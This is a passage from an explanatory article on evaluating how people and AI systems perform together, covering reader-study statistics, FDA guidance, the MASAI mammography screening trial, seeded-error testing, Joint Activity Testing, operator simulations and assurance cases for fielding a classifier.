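With five readers, the study would need only 126 cases if the tester treated the readers as fixed by dropping A/n, but the result would then apply only to those five people. Treating the cases as fixed instead would reduce the number to 166 and limit the result to those scans. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general, and complain that published studies too often don't state which populations their conclusions cover.

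A study can have each reader judge only some of the cases. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) shows several ways to do this, such as dividing the cases into batches and giving readers random batches. This reduces the work for each reader, but the study usually needs more cases in total. A study that uses different readers for the two conditions needs more of them. In Hillis and Schartz's example, it takes 20 readers to match the precision that eight readers achieve by working under both conditions, with about the same number of cases.

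#### What the regulator asks for

US rules require makers of certain image-analysis devices to show that the device improves readers' performance, so a good result for the software alone is not enough. FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study with readers and patients who resemble those the device is for. Studies usually compare reading with the device to the same kind of reading without it. If the device acts as a second reader, a study can also compare reading with the device to having two clinicians read the same scan.

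FDA also wants the maker to choose the statistical analysis and the criteria for success before the study starts. This prevents the maker from trying several measures and reporting the one that looks best. The confidence intervals should account for differences between readers and between cases, and for uncertainty in the answer key where that matters.

The recommended main measure is the AUC or something similar, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that readers call positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients they call negative. The FDA wants both calculated from an actual decision, such as whether to recall the patient, because the AUC can improve when readers become more confident about cancers they would have recalled anyway. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* found a modest rise in AUC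 without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

The FDA recommends reporting results separately for factors that could affect performance, such as the type, size and location of the abnormality. Testers should also report results separately by whether the machine was right, because a gain on cases it marked correctly could otherwise hide a loss on cases it missed.

### The MASAI trial

Reader studies happen away from real patients, but a trial of a whole workflow shows what happens to patients when a clinic changes how people and software share the work. The Swedish MASAI trial tested such a change in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

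Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

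The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some are missed at screening and others develop afterward. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not inferior to double reading, which meant ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
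|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its target. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The data do not establish this, because they are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. Although the trial included more than 100,000 women, the comparison depends on about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

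The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but AI-supported screening found nearly 80 more cancers and was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Because random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undiscovered beyond the follow-up period without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that finding them brought little benefit.

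The new workflow also reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% in an earlier report from the trial, according to ecancer. A clinic with too few radiologists could reasonably adopt the workflow on this evidence, even if it only performs as well as double reading.

The trial does not show which part of the workflow produced the result, because the two groups differed in both the number of readers and the help they received. It also had no group screened by AI alone. The overall rates do not show what radiologists did when the software wrongly rated a mammogram as low-risk. Such a mammogram could lose its second reader, and the remaining reader could be falsely reassured. Counting interval cancers by the software's original rating would help to show how often this happened.

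A trial like this also takes years. More than three years passed between the last enrolment and publication in January 2026, and developers can update software several times in that period. Researchers can check an update in weeks with a reader study, though they can't measure interval cancers that way.

### What 600 judgements can show

Suppose 20 analysts each check a classifier's labels on 30 photographs, and all 600 final decisions are correct. If the decisions were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.5%. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/N after N independent trials with no failures, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

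But an analyst who is careful on one photograph is likely to be careful on the next, so decisions by the same person are correlated. The formula for correlated forecasters can be applied to each person's decisions. With n people, m cases each and a within-person correlation ρ:

effective number of decisions = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, the 600 decisions carry as much information as about 154 independent ones (600/3.9), so the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 2%.

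| People | Cases each | Within-person correlation | Effective number | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 600 | 0.50% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.1 | 154 | 1.95% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.3 | 62 | 4.85% |
| 60 | 10 | 0.1 | 316 | 0.95% |

The last row shows that recruiting more people helps more than giving each person more cases. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number could not exceed 200, however long they worked. But short sessions may miss a later decline in people's attention.

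These limits are approximate. A tester who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every decision is the same, so the tester has to take the value from a pilot study or earlier tests. The calculation also assumes that the photographs add no correlation. If all 20 analysts judge the same 30 photographs, the results are weak evidence about other photographs. The B/m term in the MRMC formula accounts for this.

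The analysts will also see very few machine errors. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, 600 decisions include about six errors on average. Even if the analysts corrected all six, and the corrections were independent, the true correction rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. If all 20 analysts judge the same 30 photographs, there is a 74% chance that the set contains no machine errors. If it does contain any, the tester usually learns how the 20 analysts react to only one or two errors.

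Collecting 100 natural errors, with a different photograph each time, would take about 10,000 decisions. This may help explain why, as Helmer and colleagues complain, testers so rarely check whether people fix a machine's mistakes.

### Seeded errors

Testers can get around this shortage by deliberately including machine errors or target cases in a test. In a set of 600 decisions, they might include 150 wrong labels instead of six. They can then estimate the correction rate much more reliably, although correlation still reduces the effective sample size.

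Real errors from the machine's past output make the best seeds because they match the kinds of errors it makes. Testers should find them by auditing a random sample of outputs rather than by collecting user reports, which leave out the errors that people tend to miss.

Airports test screeners during normal work with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and a message then reveals that the threat was not real. The airport can measure how many projected threats each screener finds, which it could not do with real bombs. To test screeners who work with automatic detection software, the tester would also need projected threats that the detection software does not mark.

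With projection, screeners may learn to recognise how inserted images look, and the same bomb image becomes familiar after a few appearances. The message also gives screeners feedback that they lack in real work, where nobody tells them about a knife they missed. This feedback makes projection useful for training, but it may also make detection rates look better than they would without projection.

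#### Getting back to real error rates

Because seeding changes the mix of cases, the raw error rate of a seeded test is misleading. Suppose that 150 of 600 labels are wrong. Analysts correct 80% of the wrong labels and spoil 3% of the correct ones. Their final error rate in the test is 7.25%. If the classifier is wrong only 1% of the time in service, the formula for a checked machine gives:

final error = 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.2%

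This corrects the mix but assumes that people behave the same way at both error rates. They probably don't, given the effect of rare targets, and an analyst who finds a wrong label on one photograph in four will become suspicious. The FDA warns that adding diseased or difficult cases to a study will probably alter readers' performance, but studies still commonly add many such cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 readers judged 500 cases, half of them cancers.

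Suspicion can affect both rates. In service, the analysts might correct only 50% of the wrong labels but spoil only 1% of the correct ones. The final error would then be about 1.5%, less than half of what the test predicted. The test would have overestimated how well people catch errors and underestimated the performance of the combined system. If most of the harm comes from uncaught errors, the overestimate would matter more, since 50% of the wrong labels would get through in service, compared with 20% in the test.

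A tester can measure this effect by giving similar groups different shares of seeded errors, perhaps 25%, 10% and 3%. If the correction rate falls as errors become rarer, the result from the 25% group is too optimistic. Even 3% may be well above the error rate in service, so the tester still has to judge how much further the correction rate will fall.

Seeding slowly during normal work, as Evans and colleagues did in their hospital study, comes closest to real conditions. If an analyst checks 200 labels a day and the tester adds two wrong ones, collecting 50 responses from each analyst takes 25 working days. Each seed needs a safeguard that removes it before anyone acts on it. A false target in a military system or a wrong dose in a hospital could do real harm if that safeguard failed, so some tasks can be seeded safely only in a simulator.

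### Joint Activity Testing

Seeded errors show how people respond to a fault, but testers also need to know under what conditions the combined system stops working well. Researchers at Ohio State University began developing Joint Activity Testing in 2020 to find this out. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as measuring how the people and the machine perform together as the challenge increases.

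The tester chooses cases ranging from easy to very difficult, including some where the machine does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it misleads people. People then work through the cases with and without the machine. The tester plots their performance against difficulty and looks for the point where performance collapses. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page offering the method for licensing, calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs and says they can show speed as well as accuracy.

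The invented results below are for analysts who label photographs in increasingly thick fog.

| Fog level | Analysts alone | Analysts with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% |
| Light | 90% | 97% |
| Moderate | 82% | 93% |
| Thick | 70% | 72% |
| Very thick | 55% | 40% |
| Average | 78% | 80% |

The classifier adds about 2 points on average, but in very thick fog it subtracts 15 points because analysts accept its wrong labels. A buyer would need to see the whole table, not just the averages, to know to switch the classifier off in very thick fog.

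#### The nurse study

The largest published experiment of this kind tested an AI tool for spotting hospital patients who are about to need emergency care. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) summarises the results. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

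In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did better if they gave higher ratings to patients with emergencies and lower ratings to the others. When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse.

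The measure seems to be how well the ratings separated the two kinds of patient, which can fall by more than 100% if the ratings reverse. Suppose that unaided participants rated emergencies 4 points higher than other cases. A fall of 100% would leave no difference, and a fall of 120% would mean rating emergencies 0.8 points lower. With the worst predictions, participants could therefore have been more worried about patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

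The AI performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so testing the two separately would have suggested that they complemented each other. But when participants saw the AI's misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. Adding notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted it. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the notes.

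These percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they do not show the average effect in a hospital. At the middle of each range (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%), the AI would improve average performance unless more than about a third of its predictions were of the worst kind. Morey and colleagues would argue that the average is the wrong measure when a single missed emergency can kill someone. That is a good reason to report both the average and the worst case, since a hospital also has to consider the emergencies that nurses would miss without the tool.

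The number of participants is impressive, especially as the laboratory's earlier studies mostly had 20 to 30. But there were only 10 patients, and only some of them came with badly misleading predictions. In the MRMC formula, A/n is tiny and B/m is large, so the results are better evidence of how nursing students respond to those 10 cases than of how a similar tool would affect care for other patients. Most participants were undergraduates who reviewed records remotely. According to Ohio State's account, the analysis allowed for clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond.

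#### What to require, and how far the curve extends

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers drew from the study. Organisations should test people and AI together, and they should do so with AI performance that ranges from strong to weak. Both requirements are sensible whatever the exact percentages. The researchers acknowledge that such testing is slower and more expensive than automatic tests of the AI alone, which is one reason for the interest in simulated operators.

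Morey and Rayo also hope to use the curves to predict performance on untested cases, which is harder to support. A curve that falls gently up to the last tested point may drop sharply just beyond it, as it does between moderate and very thick fog in the invented table. Cases can also be difficult in more than one way, so analysts who cope with fog may still fail on a new type of vehicle.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force, found little research or guidance on evaluating people and AI at the limits of what the AI can do. It describes a promising approach in which researchers disturb a simulated system and measure how the people and machines behave before, during and afterward. This can show how quickly a team recovers, unlike a graph of average performance at each level of difficulty.

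Some failures come from conditions that testers didn't think to include. The National Academies cite an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only in the field. Watching people at work before designing an experiment would help testers choose which kinds of difficulty to vary.

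### Workload, eye movements and trust

Error rates show whether a combined system fails, but often not why. In the mammography experiment, readers may have overlooked unmarked cancers, or seen them and judged them harmless. An eye tracker could help tell these explanations apart by recording whether readers looked at the tumour. If they never did, a better search procedure might help. If they looked at it for several seconds and then dismissed it, they more likely need better training in judging what they see.

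Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, reviewed many such measures and found no agreed set. Researchers assess attention from eye movements and how long people look at an area. They assess stress from hormones in blood, saliva or urine, or from heartbeat patterns. They also count how often an operator intervenes.

Measures of gaze, workload and intervention frequency need to be interpreted alongside an error rate. A person can look directly at a wrong label without realising it is wrong. Low workload may mean that the machine is helping or that the person has stopped checking. An operator who intervenes often may be correcting many errors or spoiling many correct outputs.

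People's own reports of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong. AI Frontiers cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that they had finished 20% faster. Researchers relying only on a questionnaire would have concluded that the tools saved time. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out whether people will want to use a system, or which part of the screen confuses them.

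Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, because a person may claim to distrust a machine and still accept nearly everything it suggests. If testers ask people to estimate how likely each output is to be right, they can check those estimates against the results. But an average estimate that matches the machine's accuracy can be misleading. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and an analyst gives every label a 90% chance of being right, the average is correct, but the analyst doesn't know which labels to check.

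## Testing more cases than people can run

A classifier can label a million photographs overnight, and tests of the algorithm usually rely on massive numbers of cases. Tests that include people are much smaller, and Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most military systems. A test covering five levels of fog, ten types of vehicle, four times of day and three levels of workload would have 600 combinations. If 20 analysts each checked 30 photographs, they would supply one decision for each combination.

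Field trials alone cannot cover enough cases. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a prediction that a driverless car would need billions of miles of realistic driving before anyone could be confident in its safety statistics. Testers therefore need ways to choose the few cases that people see, or to calculate what would happen in the rest.

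| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction hazard analysis | A diagram of what the person and the machine each do | Analysts ask how each exchange could fail and trace the consequences | A list of failures to prevent or test | It gives no rates and misses whatever the analysts fail to imagine |
| Simulated operator | Models of the person, the machine and the surroundings | A computer runs them together through many cases | Predicted times and errors | Real people may behave differently |
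| Interaction fuzzing | Lists of settings, system states and human actions | A computer tries many combinations, and people repeat a few | Combinations that cause trouble | It does not show how often people take those actions |
| Human study joined to a simulation | Correction and override rates from a small study | The simulation applies those rates to many cases | A predicted error rate with a range | The rates may not hold in other conditions |

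### Hazard analysis before anything is built

Testers can look for dangerous interactions before there is any software to run. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a five-step method. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes, then mark every point where information or a command passes between them. They apply a general list of failures to each exchange and rewrite the relevant ones for the particular system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

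The general list comes from two sets of questions. One set covers whether the person uses the machine's output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or stops using it. The other covers how often the machine's output is acceptable, whether bad outputs follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same result. Analysts also ask whether a small change in the input can change the output a lot, how the machine reports uncertainty, and how it performs at the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

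Larwood and colleagues use a hypothetical tool for air traffic controllers as an example. When a pilot unexpectedly asks to land, the tool recommends a place for the aircraft in the landing order, and the controller accepts the recommendation or makes another plan. The example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its pilot declared a fuel emergency.

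In one exchange, the tool displays its recommendation on the controller's screen. One possible failure is that the controller cannot understand it in time, so the tool saves no time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the tool or follow it without understanding it. Two possible causes are that the traffic is at the edge of what the tool can handle and that the recommended order keeps changing in response to small changes in the data.

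The two causes need different remedies. Designers could add a warning for unusual traffic, although the tool may have difficulty recognising it. They could stop the order from changing constantly by making the tool keep its recommendation until another order is clearly better. The airport could also watch for controllers with unusual acceptance patterns.

This analysis would show a tester the need to include cases where recommendations shift under time pressure, which a random sample of ordinary landings might never contain. But it does not show how likely the failure is, and Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing consequences. Their example is also too simple to show whether the method finds failures that existing methods miss. In the 737 MAX assessment, a diagram might have led Boeing's engineers to consider the extra alarms, but only if they had drawn everything that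 the faulty sensor affected.

### Models of the operator

Testers need a model of the person that can run alongside the machine to estimate how often a failure will happen. Wang and Pinto divide models of people into three kinds. Descriptive models are verbal accounts, such as "tired analysts check less", and produce no numbers. Computational models produce predictions that a tester can compare with measurements. Formal models are mathematical descriptions that engineers can use to prove properties of a system, for example that no sequence of the modelled commands launches a missile from standby. The proof covers only the behaviour in the model, so it would not rule out an operator giving a permitted command by mistake.

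Fitts's law is a simple computational model. It predicts that the time to point at a target rises in proportion to the logarithm of D/W, where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Doubling the distance to a button adds a fixed amount of time, and doubling the button's width subtracts the same amount. Models of judgement are harder to build. Many depend on states such as workload, trust and boredom, which researchers cannot measure directly. Even workload has no commonly accepted formal definition.

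A programmer can put errors into a simulated operator in several ways. The programmer can have errors occur at random at a fixed rate, perhaps one estimated with HEART, or make the rate depend on a hidden state, so that misses become more common as workload rises. The programmer can also insert a particular wrong action, such as pressing a button too late. Testers can then see what that error would lead to, but they still need data from people to know how often it happens.

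To check the model, testers should use it to predict how new people will behave in new conditions, then compare its predictions with those people's average error, response times and the particular cases they get wrong. A model that errs at random and one that errs only in fog can both match an average error of 10%, but only the second would predict more errors in a foggy week. Small studies can also fail to rule out poor models. If people correct 35 of 50 independent machine errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, so models that predict 60% and 80% would both appear to fit.

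In *Performance measures and sim-to-real gap assessment of human-autonomy teaming in obstacle avoidance*, Mai, Julius and Mishra (2025) propose testing how well programmed behaviour based on cognitive models imitates real participants who avoid obstacles together with an autonomous system.

#### Language models in place of participants

A language model could substitute for a human checker only if it failed on the same cases as people, not just at the same rate. The substitution is attractive because a model could answer thousands of test cases cheaply.

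On the AI safety tasks in Shi and colleagues (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unaided people had similar average accuracy, but the published figures imply an error consistency of only about 0.39. Sonnet was right on 41% of the items that people got wrong. A simulated checker based on Sonnet's answers would therefore catch many errors that people miss, but it would also overlook some that people catch.

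Shi and colleagues asked Sonnet to give the right answer, not to imitate a person, so a model prompted or trained to imitate people might do better. But Byun and Wilder's attempts to make models reason differently from people suggest that changing a model's error pattern with a prompt may be difficult.

A group of simulated participants may also vary too little. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so 20 simulated analysts might provide much less information than 20 people. If the machine under test is also a language model, the simulated checker may share its errors and make human checking look less useful than it is. A language model also doesn't tire during a shift unless the tester adds a rule for fatigue. These results support using language models to find unclear instructions before a human trial, but not using them to estimate a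 correction rate.

### Searching for bad interactions

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) applied it to the actions of people who supervise small drones. One of their own drones had crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not specified what the drone should do at the boundary, had left the throttle in the wrong position and had reacted too late.

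At the first level of realism, a program replaces the pilot. Chambers and colleagues listed flight modes, throttle positions, winds, boundary settings and three human actions: changing the mode, moving the throttle and cutting the motors. These gave about 160,000 combinations, and the computer tried 700 of them (0.4%). They sorted the results into nine clusters of similar flights and chose 29 tests for people to repeat.

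At the second level, a person operated the simulated drone with a real radio controller, while a phone app gave instructions on what to do and when. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 results problematic, though they initially agreed on only 17 of the 29. In three tests, the pilot cut the motors. The drone landed in one, flew home in another, and worked against the pilot's commands and crashed in the third. The reviewers counted the flight home as a problem too, because the pilot would not have expected it.

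The third level is a flight test in the field. Chambers and colleagues report one such test in one passage but refer to two in another.

The automated runs found combinations that led to abnormal flights, but the researchers had to imagine how a pilot would have reacted. The tests with people exposed two faults the team had not known about: the autopilot could ignore a pilot's command, and a switch on the controller could put the drone into a mode where it stopped responding to that controller.

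Field experience explained a third problem. Pilots almost always moved the throttle during take-off, as the procedure required, but often left it slightly out of position because they were busy with several drones. A reminder would have added to their workload, so the team redesigned the take-off to make the step unnecessary. A field test confirmed that the change worked.

The researchers deliberately selected abnormal cases, so the 19 problematic results do not mean that two-thirds of flights go wrong. The app also told people to make the mistakes, so the tests could not measure how often pilots would make them unprompted. The simulator also missed some faults. One appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in simulation. If each take-off were independent, a single field test would miss such a fault 86% of the time, and a tester would need 20 take-offs for a 95% chance of seeing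 it.

### The minefield simulation

Singh and Szajnfarber varied how the person and the machine divide the work, rather than the operator's actions. In their 2025 simulation, an unmanned ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone films the road ahead, and the person or the AI classifies it as clear or not clear with some level of confidence. The person or the AI then chooses a road, the vehicle moves, and the process repeats until it arrives. The AI is fast but its accuracy varies greatly with the terrain, while the person is slower but more consistent.

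In one arrangement, the person approves the AI's classifications and redoes those with low confidence. In another, the terrain determines which of them classifies the road. In a third, the AI overrules the person if they disagree and the AI is much more confident.

*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, by Singh and Szajnfarber, describes an earlier, simpler version in which the AI needs 1 minute to assess a road and the person needs 30. Driving along a road takes 20 minutes, and a mine adds 40.

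| | Average crossing time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| AI and person together | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| Person alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

Two of these figures are doubtful. One is the time for the person alone, which another slide gives as 137 minutes, so the combination could save 35 minutes or 110. The other is the AI's average of 0.26 mines hit per run. The AI hit one mine in 18.4% of runs and two in 1.6%, which averages 0.22. Using 0.22 also reproduces the crossing time of 75.6 minutes, so 0.26 is probably a mistake.

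The combination's crossing time was between those of the AI and the person. In the 2025 version, however, some combinations fell outside the range between the person alone and the machine alone, although only the arrangement had changed. The earlier timings show how this can happen. Approving a classification takes 5 minutes, so each road takes 6 minutes, plus 30 if the person redoes the work. If the person redoes more than 80% of the roads, the combination assesses them more slowly than the person would alone. Measuring the person and the machine separately would therefore not give a tester safe upper and lower limits for the combined system.

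The arrangement, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping mine density and confidence the same greatly changed the relative performance of some arrangements. Statistical significance means less here than in a human study, because researchers can add computer runs until even a trivial difference becomes significant.

#### Rules in place of people

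All the human behaviour in the simulation came from written rules. For example, a simulated person lowered the confidence threshold for approving the AI's classifications after each correct decision, and raised it by 20% after the vehicle hit a mine. This is a plausible account of trust, but the simulation cannot show that real operators behave this way.

The follow-up in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), covers 21 arrangements, with 5,000 runs in each environment. The table shows the accuracy it assumes and how far a person's average accuracy exceeds the AI's before the person tires.

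| Terrain | Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Person's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 70% to 85% | 55% to 75% | 12.5 points |
| Grassy | 75% to 85% | 65% to 75% | 10 points |
| Wooded | 65% to 75% | 55% to 75% | 5 points |
| Swampy | 65% to 70% | 60% to 70% | 2.5 points |
| Sandy | 70% to 80% | 80% to 85% | −7.5 points |

The simulated person also gets tired. In the tests of map size, each decision lowers the bottom of the person's accuracy range by 0.3% and the top by 0.2%, up to a limit. If these are percentage points, the person's average accuracy falls by about 0.25 points per decision. At that rate, the person loses a starting lead of 10 points over the AI on grassy roads after 40 decisions, and loses the lead on wooded roads after only 20.

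On small maps, the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines. On larger maps, the person alone and the person approving the AI's work did worse, while the AI alone did about the same. Dividing the roads by terrain also worked fairly well on large maps, but it lost its advantage on maps with a single terrain, where either the person or the AI had to classify every road. Terrain affected results least when the person worked alone or could delegate to the AI, but these arrangements were not always the fastest or safest.

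The rules made tired people perform worse on large maps, so that decline isn't a finding. The useful result is that the same fatigue did far more harm in some arrangements than in others. The terrain rule oddly gives wooded and swampy roads to the AI, even though a fresh person is more accurate there on average, but the AI's speed may justify this.

Other assumptions probably make the combinations look better than they would be in practice: that confidence always equals accuracy, and that a person is always available and never slows down. The INCOSE article contrasts this constant availability with Waymo's driverless taxis, which outnumber their remote staff. That usually works, but a power cut in San Francisco stalled many of the taxis at once.

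The rule for approving classifications also changed between versions. In 2025, the threshold depended on the AI's record, while in 2026 it fell by 0.5% with every decision the person made. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, so the choice of rule could change which one looks best. The dissertation recommends using such simulations to decide which arrangements to test with people, which is sensible because a tester who can try only three of 21 arrangements needs some way to choose them.

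### Setting a simulation's rates from a human study

Testers can replace some of the written rules with measured rates. They run a small study to estimate the correction rate c and the wrongful override rate v, then apply both rates to a large set of simulated cases using the formula for a checked machine.

Suppose that, after allowing for correlation, a study is worth 50 independent machine errors and 200 independent correct outputs. The analysts correct 35 of the errors and spoil 4 of the correct outputs, so c is 70% and v is 2%. If the machine is wrong on 5% of simulated photographs, the predicted final error is:

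0.05 × (1 − 0.70) + 0.95 × 0.02 = 3.4%

The check appears to help, but this is uncertain because the true value of c could be from about 56% to 81%, and v from about 1% to 5%. To account for this uncertainty, the computer draws a plausible value for each rate, runs all the cases and records the final error, then repeats the process thousands of times with new values. The middle 95% of the results run from about 2% to 6%. The machine alone has an error rate of 5%, so the check might lower the error rate or raise it.

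Adding simulated photographs would not show whether people and the machine together make fewer errors than the machine alone. A million of them would fix the machine's error rate to within about 0.04 percentage points, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the people. Adding correct outputs to the human study would help more than adding machine errors. With four times as many machine errors and the same rates, the range would still be about 2% to 6%. With four times as many correct outputs, it would narrow to about 2.5% to 4.7%, which is below the machine's error rate. A tester interested mainly in corrections might have paid for more machine errors instead.

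This range covers only chance variation in the study, not correction rates that change with conditions. Suppose analysts correct 80% of the machine's errors on clear photographs and 40% on foggy ones. If three-quarters of the errors in the study were on clear photographs, the average correction rate is 70%. Suppose also that half the photographs in winter are foggy, and that the machine is wrong on 20% of foggy photographs and 1% of clear ones. A simulation of winter that used the 70% average would leave 3.2% of all photographs with uncorrected machine errors, while one that used the separate rates would leave 6.1%. Testers therefore need a separate rate for each important condition, and each rate requires more data from people.

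Joint Activity Testing could supply some of these rates. But a simulation of 10,000 patients based on Ohio State University's nurse study would still depend on how people responded to only ten patients.

In 2024, Helmer and colleagues called effective modelling and simulation highly desirable but "not currently achievable in any validated manner". They also saw no demonstrated way to overcome the small number of human test cases or understand the resulting risk. Their judgement still seems right for whole combined systems, because the minefield work relies on assumed behaviour and Mai and colleagues only propose a comparison with real participants. It is too broad for narrow tasks such as pointing at a button, where researchers have long compared models with measurements. However, accurately predicting how fast an analyst clicks "approve" does not show whether approval was the right decision.

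A partial solution is to simulate everything except the person. In *The need for a socio-technical systems testbed to support characterization and evaluation*, Szajnfarber, Verma and colleagues compare this to earthquake engineering, where researchers shake a real building joint while a computer simulates the rest of the building and its forces on the joint. The second level of HIFuzz similarly pairs a real pilot with a simulated drone. The number of people still limits how many cases a tester can run, but the tester needs them only for the part of the system that is hardest to model.

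## From test results to a decision to field the system

The official who decides whether to field a system usually works outside the organisation that tested it. Richard and colleagues point out that this official also has to weigh operational need, cost and schedule. The official needs to know what the tests found and why the findings should hold in service. An assurance case is a structured argument that links test evidence to a claim that a system is fit for a stated use.

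The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers observed, and the argument is the reason those observations support a claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument, because they look complete. For example, testers can infer little about how the system will perform in winter from good results on 5,000 photographs if all the photographs come from one summer.

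### A short assurance case

Suppose an air force wants analysts to check a classifier's labels on daylight drone photographs of vehicles in one region. Four narrower claims support the main claim that at most 3% of the final labels will be wrong. The figures are invented, and the limits are the ends of 95% confidence intervals that allow for differences between analysts.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
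| Machine errors: the classifier mislabels at most 5% of photographs | It mislabelled 4.4% of 5,000 photographs from ordinary missions, chosen at random (upper limit 5%) |
| Correction rate: analysts correct at least 60% of its errors | 20 analysts each checked 400 labels, including 20 known errors, and corrected 68% of the errors (lower limit 60%) |
| Wrongful overrides: analysts spoil at most 1% of its correct labels | In the same test, they spoiled 0.5% of the correct labels (upper limit 1%) |
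| Joint errors: working separately, an analyst and the classifier are both wrong on at most 2% of photographs | Analysts who could not see the labels classified 1,000 photographs chosen at random, and both were wrong on 11 (upper limit 2%) |

With the first three rates at their limits, the formula for a checked machine gives:

final error = 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%

The measured rates give a lower figure, about 1.9%. The formula does not use the joint error rate, but that rate is a check on the correction rate, because analysts are unlikely to correct many wrong labels in cases they would have gotten wrong without the label.

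The argument then has to show that the test matched use in service. Richard and colleagues say that the article under test, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measures all have to match. In this example, the article is one version of the classifier together with analysts who have had the standard training. The conditions include shifts of normal length and a realistic rate of machine errors, which is why one label in 20 was wrong. The cases come from ordinary missions in the same region. The measure scores each answer only as right or wrong, which treats all errors as equally harmful, so the air force would need another claim if mistaking a bus for a missile launcher mattered more than the reverse.

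The next table shows what could happen if testers left out one piece of evidence and assumed the claim was true. The other rates stay at their limits.

| Claim without evidence | What might be true | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | The classifier mislabels 12% of photographs from this region | 5.7% |
| Correction rate | Analysts correct 20% of its errors | 5.0% |
| Wrongful overrides | Analysts spoil 4% of its correct labels | 5.8% |
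| Joint errors | The known errors were unusually easy to spot, and analysts correct only 34% of ordinary ones | 4.3% |

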